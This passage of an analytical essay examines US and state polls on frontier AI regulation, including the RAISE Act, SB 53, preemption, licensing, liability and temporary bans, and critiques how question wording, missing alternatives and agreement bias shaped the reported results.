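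Shelter's figures by race and ethnicity are also hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 84%. It reports support of 97% among Black voters, 90% among white voters and 79% among Hispanic voters. These can average 84% only if Hispanic voters made up more than half the sample, or if voters from other groups were far less supportive. Neither is likely in New York, and Shelter doesn't explain the mismatch.

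Shelter told legislators that voters would reward them for backing the act, because 64% said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who did and 4% said less likely. In AIPI's July 2024 poll on SB 1047, which offered "it wouldn't make a difference" as an answer, 38% said they would be more likely to. The petition *Ask Governor Hochul to sign the RAISE Act* stated that 84% of New Yorkers "support the bill's goals", which is a safer reading of the poll than Shelter's claim that they support the act itself.

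### Anthropic's poll in Massachusetts

Anthropic, which had supported SB 53, paid for a survey in Massachusetts while legislators there were considering similar rules. MassINC Polling Group contacted people from the voter file by phone, text and online between 23 June and 1 July 2026. It asked about a proposal to make the largest AI companies assess catastrophic risks, publish safety plans, report serious incidents to the attorney general and face penalties if they didn't comply. It found that 75% supported the proposal (51% strongly) and 13% opposed it.

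This question covers the main duties in a transparency law more fully than Shelter's description does, but it offers no argument against them. The earlier questions also drew attention to AI's dangers. Respondents had first been asked whether they worried more that rules would slow "useful innovation" or that a lack of rules "could create serious risks" (78% chose the risks), and then how likely AI was to enable chemical, biological or nuclear harm without regulation. Few had much of an opinion beforehand, since 81% had heard little or nothing about the state's plans.

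The closest thing to a poll on SB 53 is a question about whether Massachusetts should adopt rules like those in New York and California. Respondents were told that these rules require the largest AI companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, which is an accurate short description of both laws. Of the respondents, 79% said yes and 12% said no.

MassINC then asked about nine provisions separately. Several match SB 53 almost exactly, including a yearly update of the safety plan, a 15-day deadline for reporting serious problems, a 24-hour deadline when lives are in danger and fines of up to $1 million. Total support ranged from 77% for the fines to about 90% for the 24-hour deadline, with whistleblower protection close to the top. The high figures may partly reflect a habit of agreeing, but that can't be the whole explanation, because only 50% of the same respondents supported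 a state fund for AI companies and research, while 31% opposed it.

The Boston public broadcaster GBH misreported two of the results. It wrote that average support for the nine provisions across all respondents was 56%. That figure comes from a slide in *How Massachusetts Sees AI*, a presentation by the pollster's president (Koczela, 2026), and is the average share of Republicans who *strongly* supported the provisions. Among all voters, an average of 68% strongly supported them, and about 85% supported them either strongly or somewhat. The mistake is easy to make because the slide's caption reads only "average support", while the chart's title specifies strong support. GBH also wrote that three-quarters of voters favoured regulations that would create a commission, but the poll question that produced the 75% figure didn't mention one.

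The commission came from the AI proposals that Senate Democrats released on 16 July, two weeks after the interviews ended, according to *Poll: Voters Want Guardrails on Large AI Companies* (State House News Service, 2026). Their bill required safety frameworks, let the attorney general sue developers and set up the commission to study further steps such as outside audits. Koczela presented the poll results on 20 July, two days before the Senate was due to debate the bill, and told the news service that they showed the bill was popular. That is a reasonable inference for the core duties, but respondents had judged an outline that was circulating before the Senate published its bill, and they had heard only what was good about it.

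### State or federal rules

State laws on frontier developers raise the question of whether Congress should set the rules instead. Both supporters and opponents of preemption, in which a federal law blocks states from making their own, can cite polling majorities. CalChamber's August 2024 poll found that Californians preferred federal to state policy by two to one. In May 2025, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media found that most voters opposed a federal ban on state AI laws (*New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, 2025). The results conflict less than they seem to because the pollsters offered different choices.

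| Poll | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenblatt for CalChamber, August 2024, California | Are AI policies best addressed at the federal or the state level? | Federal 51%, state 25% |
| AIPI with Ball, September 2024, California | If Congress doesn't act, should California lead, or should only the federal government regulate? | California 47%, federal only 34% |
| Common Sense Media, May 2025, nationwide | Should the budget bill stop states from regulating AI for ten years? | 59% oppose |
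| AIPI, June 2026, nationwide | Should states be free to regulate AI, barred from it, or allowed to until Congress legislates? | Free 20%, barred 16%, until Congress legislates 50% |
| MassINC Polling Group, June–July 2026, Massachusetts | Should the state take a leading role or wait for the federal government? | Lead 66%, wait 21% |

CalChamber's question came right after its hostile description of SB 1047, which may have pushed some people towards the federal answer. The larger problem is Rosenblatt's interpretation of the result, which appeared under a heading saying that Californians want AI policy set by the federal government and "not California". Someone can prefer a national law and still want a state law while there is no national one. The joint poll covered that situation a month later, and the California option led by 13 points, even though the other option included the warning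 about a patchwork of state laws.

AIPI had reported a bigger lead for California in July 2024, when 57% said the state should lead on regulating AI and 16% said it should avoid harsh regulation. But AIPI hadn't offered federal rules as an alternative, and it had worded the other option as a warning about "overly harsh regulations", which few people would want. The joint poll's 47–34 is the fairer measure of what Californians thought about the state acting alone.

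Echelon Insights polled 1,022 voters for Common Sense Media about a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which was in the budget bill that the House of Representatives had passed in May 2025. Common Sense Media was leading a coalition of 77 organisations against the ban at the time. The results varied with the wording of the question. When asked whether the bill should include the ban, 59% of voters were opposed, and Republicans were opposed by 50% to 31%. A larger share, 81% of voters and 78% of Republicans, agreed with a statement that ended "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The 59% is the better measure of opposition to the ban. Even that result is only indirectly about frontier developers, since the ban would have covered state AI laws in general and much of the questionnaire was about children's safety online.

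In the same poll, 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. CalChamber's poll did not offer that answer, which could explain much of its respondents' apparent preference for federal regulation.

A year later the dispute had moved to a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that opposed the bill, said it would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws on the development of AI models. The group hired Public Policy Polling to survey likely voters in both members' districts in May 2026. Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports that 56% of 866 voters in Obernolte's district and 63% of 637 in Trahan's opposed efforts to "weaken" laws on catastrophic risk. In the same districts, 43% and 58%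 said they would be less likely to support a candidate who backed such efforts.

If the questions used the word "weaken", as the press release does, they assumed the point in dispute. The bill's supporters would say that it replaces many state laws with one national standard, and a fair question would have to mention that standard. The Massachusetts result is especially hard to interpret because the release refers to "existing laws governing catastrophic risk", and Massachusetts had no such law at the time. Voters there may have been thinking of California's law or of no particular law.

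The Massachusetts poll for Anthropic covered federal inaction better because it included a follow-up question for the 21% who wanted the state to wait. Of that group, 43% said Massachusetts should pass its own rules if the federal government did nothing, and 47% said it shouldn't. Together with the 66% who wanted the state to lead anyway, about 75% of respondents favoured state rules if Washington fails to act, and only about 10% were firmly against. Anthropic's lobbyist Beauclarine Thomas also assumed federal inaction when telling GBH that the real choice was "state action versus no action".

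AIPI's June 2026 question is the most useful of these for the preemption debate because it separates people who want state laws permanently from those who want them temporarily. The 20% who would leave states free to regulate and the 50% who would let them regulate until Congress acts make a 70% majority against blocking state laws now. Adding the same 50% to the 16% who would bar states altogether gives 66% who would apparently accept federal rules in place of state ones eventually. Democrats and Republicans answered similarly, so both supporters and opponents of preemption could claim a bipartisan majority. But AIPI asked only about "federal legislation", without saying how strict it would be, so the results don't show whether voters would give up their state's rules for a federal law much weaker than SB 53.

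## Polls on government approval, liability and bans

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are transparency laws, so frontier developers can still release models without prior approval. Pollsters have asked Americans about stricter rules since 2023, and majorities support most of them. Majorities also support most of the milder rules, so a large majority for government approval doesn't by itself show that people want more than transparency. The results depend a lot on which other options the pollster offered.

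### Slowing down, pausing and licensing in 2023

AIPI began its polling with a YouGov survey of 1,001 voters in July 2023. Its launch press release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, reported that 72% preferred to slow AI development down and 8% to speed it up. AI Impacts, a research group, lists two versions of the question in its catalogue *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), which ran to early 2024. Respondents favored slowing down by 72% to 12% in one version and by 82% to 8% in the other, which included brief arguments. AIPI seems to have taken the 72% from the first version and the 8% from the second, though both show large majorities for slowing down.

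Although 82% of voters chose "go slowly and deliberately", that option isn't a policy, and the same voters gave less support to actual rules.

| AIPI and YouGov, July 2023 | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly and deliberately, or speed up | 82% | 8% |
| Slow AI development down, or develop it more quickly | 72% | 12% |
| Make developers demonstrate that an advanced model is safe before release | 65% | 11% |
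| Require a licence, safety evaluations and independent audits | 64% | 13% |
| Legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |

Support for a pause also varied with wording. In early April 2023, YouGov found 69% in favour of a six-month pause on some AI development and 13% against, but respondents had just read a message supporting a pause. About a week later, YouGov modified the questions and found 58% in favour and 23% against. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, showed respondents messages on both sides and found 51% in favour and 25% against.

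Licensing looked more popular, partly because pollsters usually asked about it on its own. In an Ipsos survey from April 2023, 77% supported making companies disclose information about their AI systems, and 74% supported the much stricter rule of making developers obtain licences or certifications. In the same survey, 38% wanted the government to have a major role in overseeing AI, while 49% wanted a minor one. It's hard to see how a government could license an industry while playing only a minor role. Many respondents probably approved of each proposal separately, without considering how much regulation they were supporting overall.

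### The 80% for certification

AIPI found its highest support for pre-release approval in June 2024, when it showed voters "four high level approaches" to AI, ranging from pausing the technology to letting companies develop it freely. It reported that 80% preferred to let companies release an advanced model only after a government board certified that they had accounted for extreme risks, and that 24% preferred to let companies regulate themselves.

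Voters can't have picked only one approach each, because 80% and 24% add up to 104% even without the other two approaches. Yet according to the press release, the question "forced voters to choose". Perhaps voters rated each approach separately or compared them in pairs. Or AIPI may have counted everyone who put an approach near the top of a list, since the same release gives 67%, 63% and 30% for three priorities that voters had ranked. In any of these cases, 80% is the share of voters who found certification acceptable or preferred it to some alternative, not necessarily the share who liked it best.

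### Liability, before and after harm

Under a liability rule, a company can release any model it likes and pays only if the model does harm. In November 2023, days after OpenAI had fired and rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman, AIPI asked 1,238 registered voters several questions about liability. It reported in *Americans Believe Sam Altman Saga Underscores Need for Government Regulations* that when someone uses an AI to commit a crime, a majority would hold both that person and the company that created the AI liable.

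The same release later says respondents think developers, "not end users", should be liable. This conflicts with the earlier statement, which fits the figures better. For example, 74% would hold a company liable if someone used its model to create a new virus, and 68% if someone used it to make nude images of people without their consent. Neither figure implies that respondents would excuse the user. A third figure, 75% for racial discrimination in hiring, seems to concern a company that uses a model on job applicants, so it is more about employers than developers.

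On a plainer question in the July 2024 poll on SB 1047, 70% of the Californians in AIPI's sample supported holding developers of large models liable for catastrophic harms their models cause, 9% were opposed and 20% were unsure. Support was 80% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans. AIPI's detailed results show 73% support among tech workers. Its press release gives 60%, which is the figure for the next question, about testing.

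In August, 80% of respondents supported liability and between 82% and 83% supported safety measures, cybersecurity protections and emergency shutdown, but only 65% supported the bill that contained all of these. The bill was also less popular than its liability provision in July, when AIPI included opponents' arguments in its question about the bill but not in its questions about the separate provisions. This difference in wording could well explain the July gap.

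AIPI's August poll also tested whether liability would be enough. *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* reports that 69% wanted the bill to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred. Only 17% agreed with holding companies liable solely after a catastrophe, which AIPI presented as Anthropic's position. Most Californians apparently wanted liability to supplement safety rules rather than replace them. This doesn't show that they supported pre-release approval, because a state can enforce safety standards without certifying each model.

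### A ban with and without an alternative

In January 2025, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polled 1,228 people for the newsletter Transformer, comparing three policies in pairs. *AIPI Toplines* (2025) gives the wording. "No regulation" left users responsible for any illegal use. "Safety mandates" required safety measures and certification by a government board before release. The "ban" made it illegal "for the time being" to build systems larger than existing ones until research had proved them safe.

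AIPI repeated the comparison in its June 2026 poll with nearly the same ban and no-regulation options. It replaced "safety mandates" with "regulatory guardrails", which required safety measures but no certification.

| Choice | January 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules or no regulation | 73%–7% | 78%–8% |
| Safety rules or a temporary ban | 58%–20% | 66%–21% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 48%–18% | 63%–17% |

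In 2026, 63% of voters chose the ban when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% chose it when guardrails were an option. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42% of voters (63 minus 21) chose the ban in the first but not the second. Most support for the ban was opposition to having no rules. AIPI draws the same conclusion in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), calling this support "a refusal of the unregulated alternative".

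Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* was less careful. It reported the 73–7 and 48–18 results from January 2025 and said the public would rather "halt AI development entirely" than let it go unchecked. But the ban in the question would have stopped only systems larger than existing ones, and 48% isn't a majority. The article also left out the result in which the ban lost 58–20.

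The consumer group Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) asserts that voters in both parties support "aggressive regulation or prohibition of AI". The memo cites Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults in which 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proved safe. This pause is close to AIPI's temporary ban, so support could be much lower if respondents could choose guardrails instead. In the same survey, 17% thought that nobody should ever develop "expert-level" AI, and another 40% wanted a halt until it was controllable and safe.

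Support for the ban over no regulation rose by 15 points between the two AIPI polls, far more than the combined margin of error of about 5.5. Much of the rise came from people making up their minds, as the unsure share fell from 34% to 20%. Among those who chose one of the two options, the share favoring the ban rose from 73% to 79%.

Support for a ban on local data centres depended less on the alternative offered. AIPI found 57% support when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, and 38% when the alternative included guardrails and help for workers. Support for the ban on more powerful AI fell by 42 points, compared with 19 here. Perhaps many people object to the data centres themselves, which rules for AI models would not address.

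### Certification makes no visible difference

AIPI asked about rules with government certification in 2025 and rules without it in 2026, which provides a rough test of whether people care about certification. Respondents preferred the rules to no regulation by 73% to 7% in 2025 and by 78% to 8% in 2026. Excluding the unsure, the rules got 91% against no regulation in both years, and 74% in 2025 and 76% in 2026 against the ban.

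The public may be happy with certification, since including it didn't lower support. Or almost any rule might beat no regulation by that much, so respondents had no reason to weigh the detail. The polls can't show which explanation is right, because they were 17 months apart and neither offered transparency on its own as an option. A voter who wanted transparency but didn't want the government to approve models had to choose something stricter or looser. A pollster could test this by asking people to choose between a transparency requirement and the same requirement plus government certification, with the main argument for each.

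The three comparisons above don't pair each option with "its strongest objection", as AIPI says its 2026 questions do. The guardrails option mentions bioweapons and AI that evades human control, which are reasons to support it, but no drawback. The no-regulation option mentions none of the benefits industry lobbyists would cite, such as faster innovation or lower prices. This wording tilts the 78–8 result toward regulation.

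In another June 2026 question, closer to the choice legislators face, AIPI asked whether companies should be free to decide if the government tests their most advanced models before release, or should have to submit them for a safety review. Voters preferred required review by 65% to 22%, though support was lower among those under 35, at 50%. But voluntary testing with no other duties is weaker than SB 53, and AIPI didn't specify whether the government could block a model that failed. Required review without that power is closer to an inspection than to pre-release approval. In a further question, AIPI likened a formal review to the one for new drugs, which does imply a power to refuse, and 68% preferred it to "light-touch oversight" (20%).

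AIPI also asked about three kinds of testing in support-or-oppose questions that gave both sides' arguments. The mildest, the federal government's existing work with AI companies to test models, got the least support, at 59%. A formal review process got 65%, and a bill requiring companies to conduct safety tests got 71%. People evidently weren't ranking these by how much they would restrict companies, and trust in the administration may have mattered more. Republicans were nine points more supportive than Democrats of the existing testing under President Trump, but the parties supported the bill equally.

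### The Maryland survey

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation presented the opposing case more fully than AIPI did. In July and August 2025, it surveyed 1,202 adults, giving them a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal. Experts from both sides had reviewed the material to check that it was accurate and that the arguments were the strongest available. The results appear in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

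Between 59% and 69% of respondents found each argument against regulation convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation. Between 77% and 84% found each argument in favour convincing. Even the lowest figures, 59% and 77%, add up to 136%, so at least 36% of respondents found arguments on both sides convincing. After considering the arguments, 79% favoured making AI programs pass a government test before anyone could use them, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. In 2024, 81% of respondents had favoured this.

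This is good evidence against the idea that AI regulation is popular only because pollsters hide the objections. There is also no sign that people consider government testing excessive. Support for the test was slightly higher than the 74% support for a milder rule that would make companies disclose training information to the government on request. But respondents judged the two proposals separately, so the survey doesn't show which they prefer.

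The survey was also limited to AI that makes decisions about people's lives, in areas such as hiring, banking, healthcare and criminal justice, and did not cover frontier models. Someone turned down for a loan can easily imagine what a bias test would check, but nobody has an equally simple test for whether a frontier model, with its thousands of uses, could help cause a catastrophe. The 79% figure may also hold for a licensing system for frontier models, but confirming that would require a separate survey.

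### Easy agreement

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), a survey of 1,099 American adults, happens to reveal the size of this effect because it included both "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and the same statement beginning "I oppose". *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) quotes both statements in full.

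*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that, excluding people with no opinion, 71% agreed with the first statement and 37% with the second. These figures total 108%, so at least about 8% must have agreed with both. If people's tendency to agree with statements raised both figures equally, real support was about 67%. That is still a clear majority, but the lead over opponents is smaller than 71% suggests. The survey's figure of 63% support for banning AI smarter than humans also comes from asking people whether they agreed with a statement.

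The highest numbers in AIPI's June 2026 poll come from such statements too. 86% agreed that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, and 82% that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. A third statement, which 84% agreed with, combined the claim that there is "a serious risk of losing control" with a call for Congress to address it. Someone who doubted the risk but saw no harm in Congress looking into it had no good answer. All three statements would still have large majorities after correcting for easy agreement. But an off switch sounds free, and AIPI didn't tell respondents who would build it or what it would cost.

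### Unfamiliar subjects and missing costs

Most people have never thought about how a government might certify an AI model, so polls may record opinions formed seconds earlier. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) gives an extreme example on a related subject. The median respondent in one survey put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 15%, but the median was 1% in another survey with a similar time frame and different answer options.

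AIPI responds that it had YouGov repeat some of its questions in 2023 and got similar results. This is reassuring about AIPI's panel, but it can't show whether the wording was fair, because YouGov used the same wording. Polls by organisations with no stake in AI policy are a better check. In March 2026, Vanderbilt University found that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI (Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026)). These majorities are much smaller than the 78% who chose guardrails in AIPI's poll.

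Detailed criticism of AIPI's national polls is hard to find. AI Impacts only calls the institute a "pro-caution advocacy organization". *Polling as Propaganda*, from the think tank ITIF, is more detailed, but it criticizes a different poll, a Blue Rose Research survey about AI and the cost of living. It objects that respondents had to choose between helping workers and letting technology companies profit, as though the two were incompatible. It also argues that the wording was loaded and that alarming results crowded out balanced ones.

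The objection to false choices applies to at least one AIPI question. In late June 2024, according to TIME, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving "as fast as possible" to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. AIPI described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which many opponents of AI regulation would also want.

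Gallup posed a fairer trade-off in its 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project. 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted faster development even if that meant fewer rules. Most people therefore supported rules even when the question mentioned a drawback, but slower development is a vague drawback, and many people may not see it as one. AIPI's question about shared international safety standards included a more pointed objection, that China would carry on without restrictions. 55% supported the standards and 26% opposed them, the weakest result among the proposals that AIPI's June 2026 poll asked people to support or oppose.

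### How much voters care

People who support regulating AI don't necessarily base their vote on it. In 2023, according to AI Impacts, fewer than 1% of Americans named AI as the country's most important problem. AIPI announced in January 2024 that *Voters Prefer Candidates Who Want to Regulate AI*, and Public Citizen's memo puts the share who do at 76%. But a question about only a candidate's position on AI leaves out everything else that decides elections, and nearly half of AIPI's Californian respondents later said that a legislator's support for SB 1047 wouldn't affect their vote.

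Concern had grown by 2026. In a Fox News poll, 40% of voters considered it extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation, and another 37% considered it very urgent. Voters aged 65 and over were more likely to give one of these two answers (84%) than those under 30 (69%). Respondents can call any number of problems urgent, however. Slightly more voters assigned a great deal of responsibility to the technology industry (54%) than to the federal government (51%).

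Some public worry about AI is about jobs rather than catastrophe. Fortune (2026) described jobs as the AI issue that matters most to Americans, in an article on a Milken Institute and Harris poll in which 80% wanted the government to start preparing the workforce. In AIPI's June 2026 poll, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, but that forecast doesn't show how highly they ranked AI among their own priorities. A legislator deciding whether to prioritize pre-release approval would learn more from a poll that had voters rank it against jobs, prices and healthcare.
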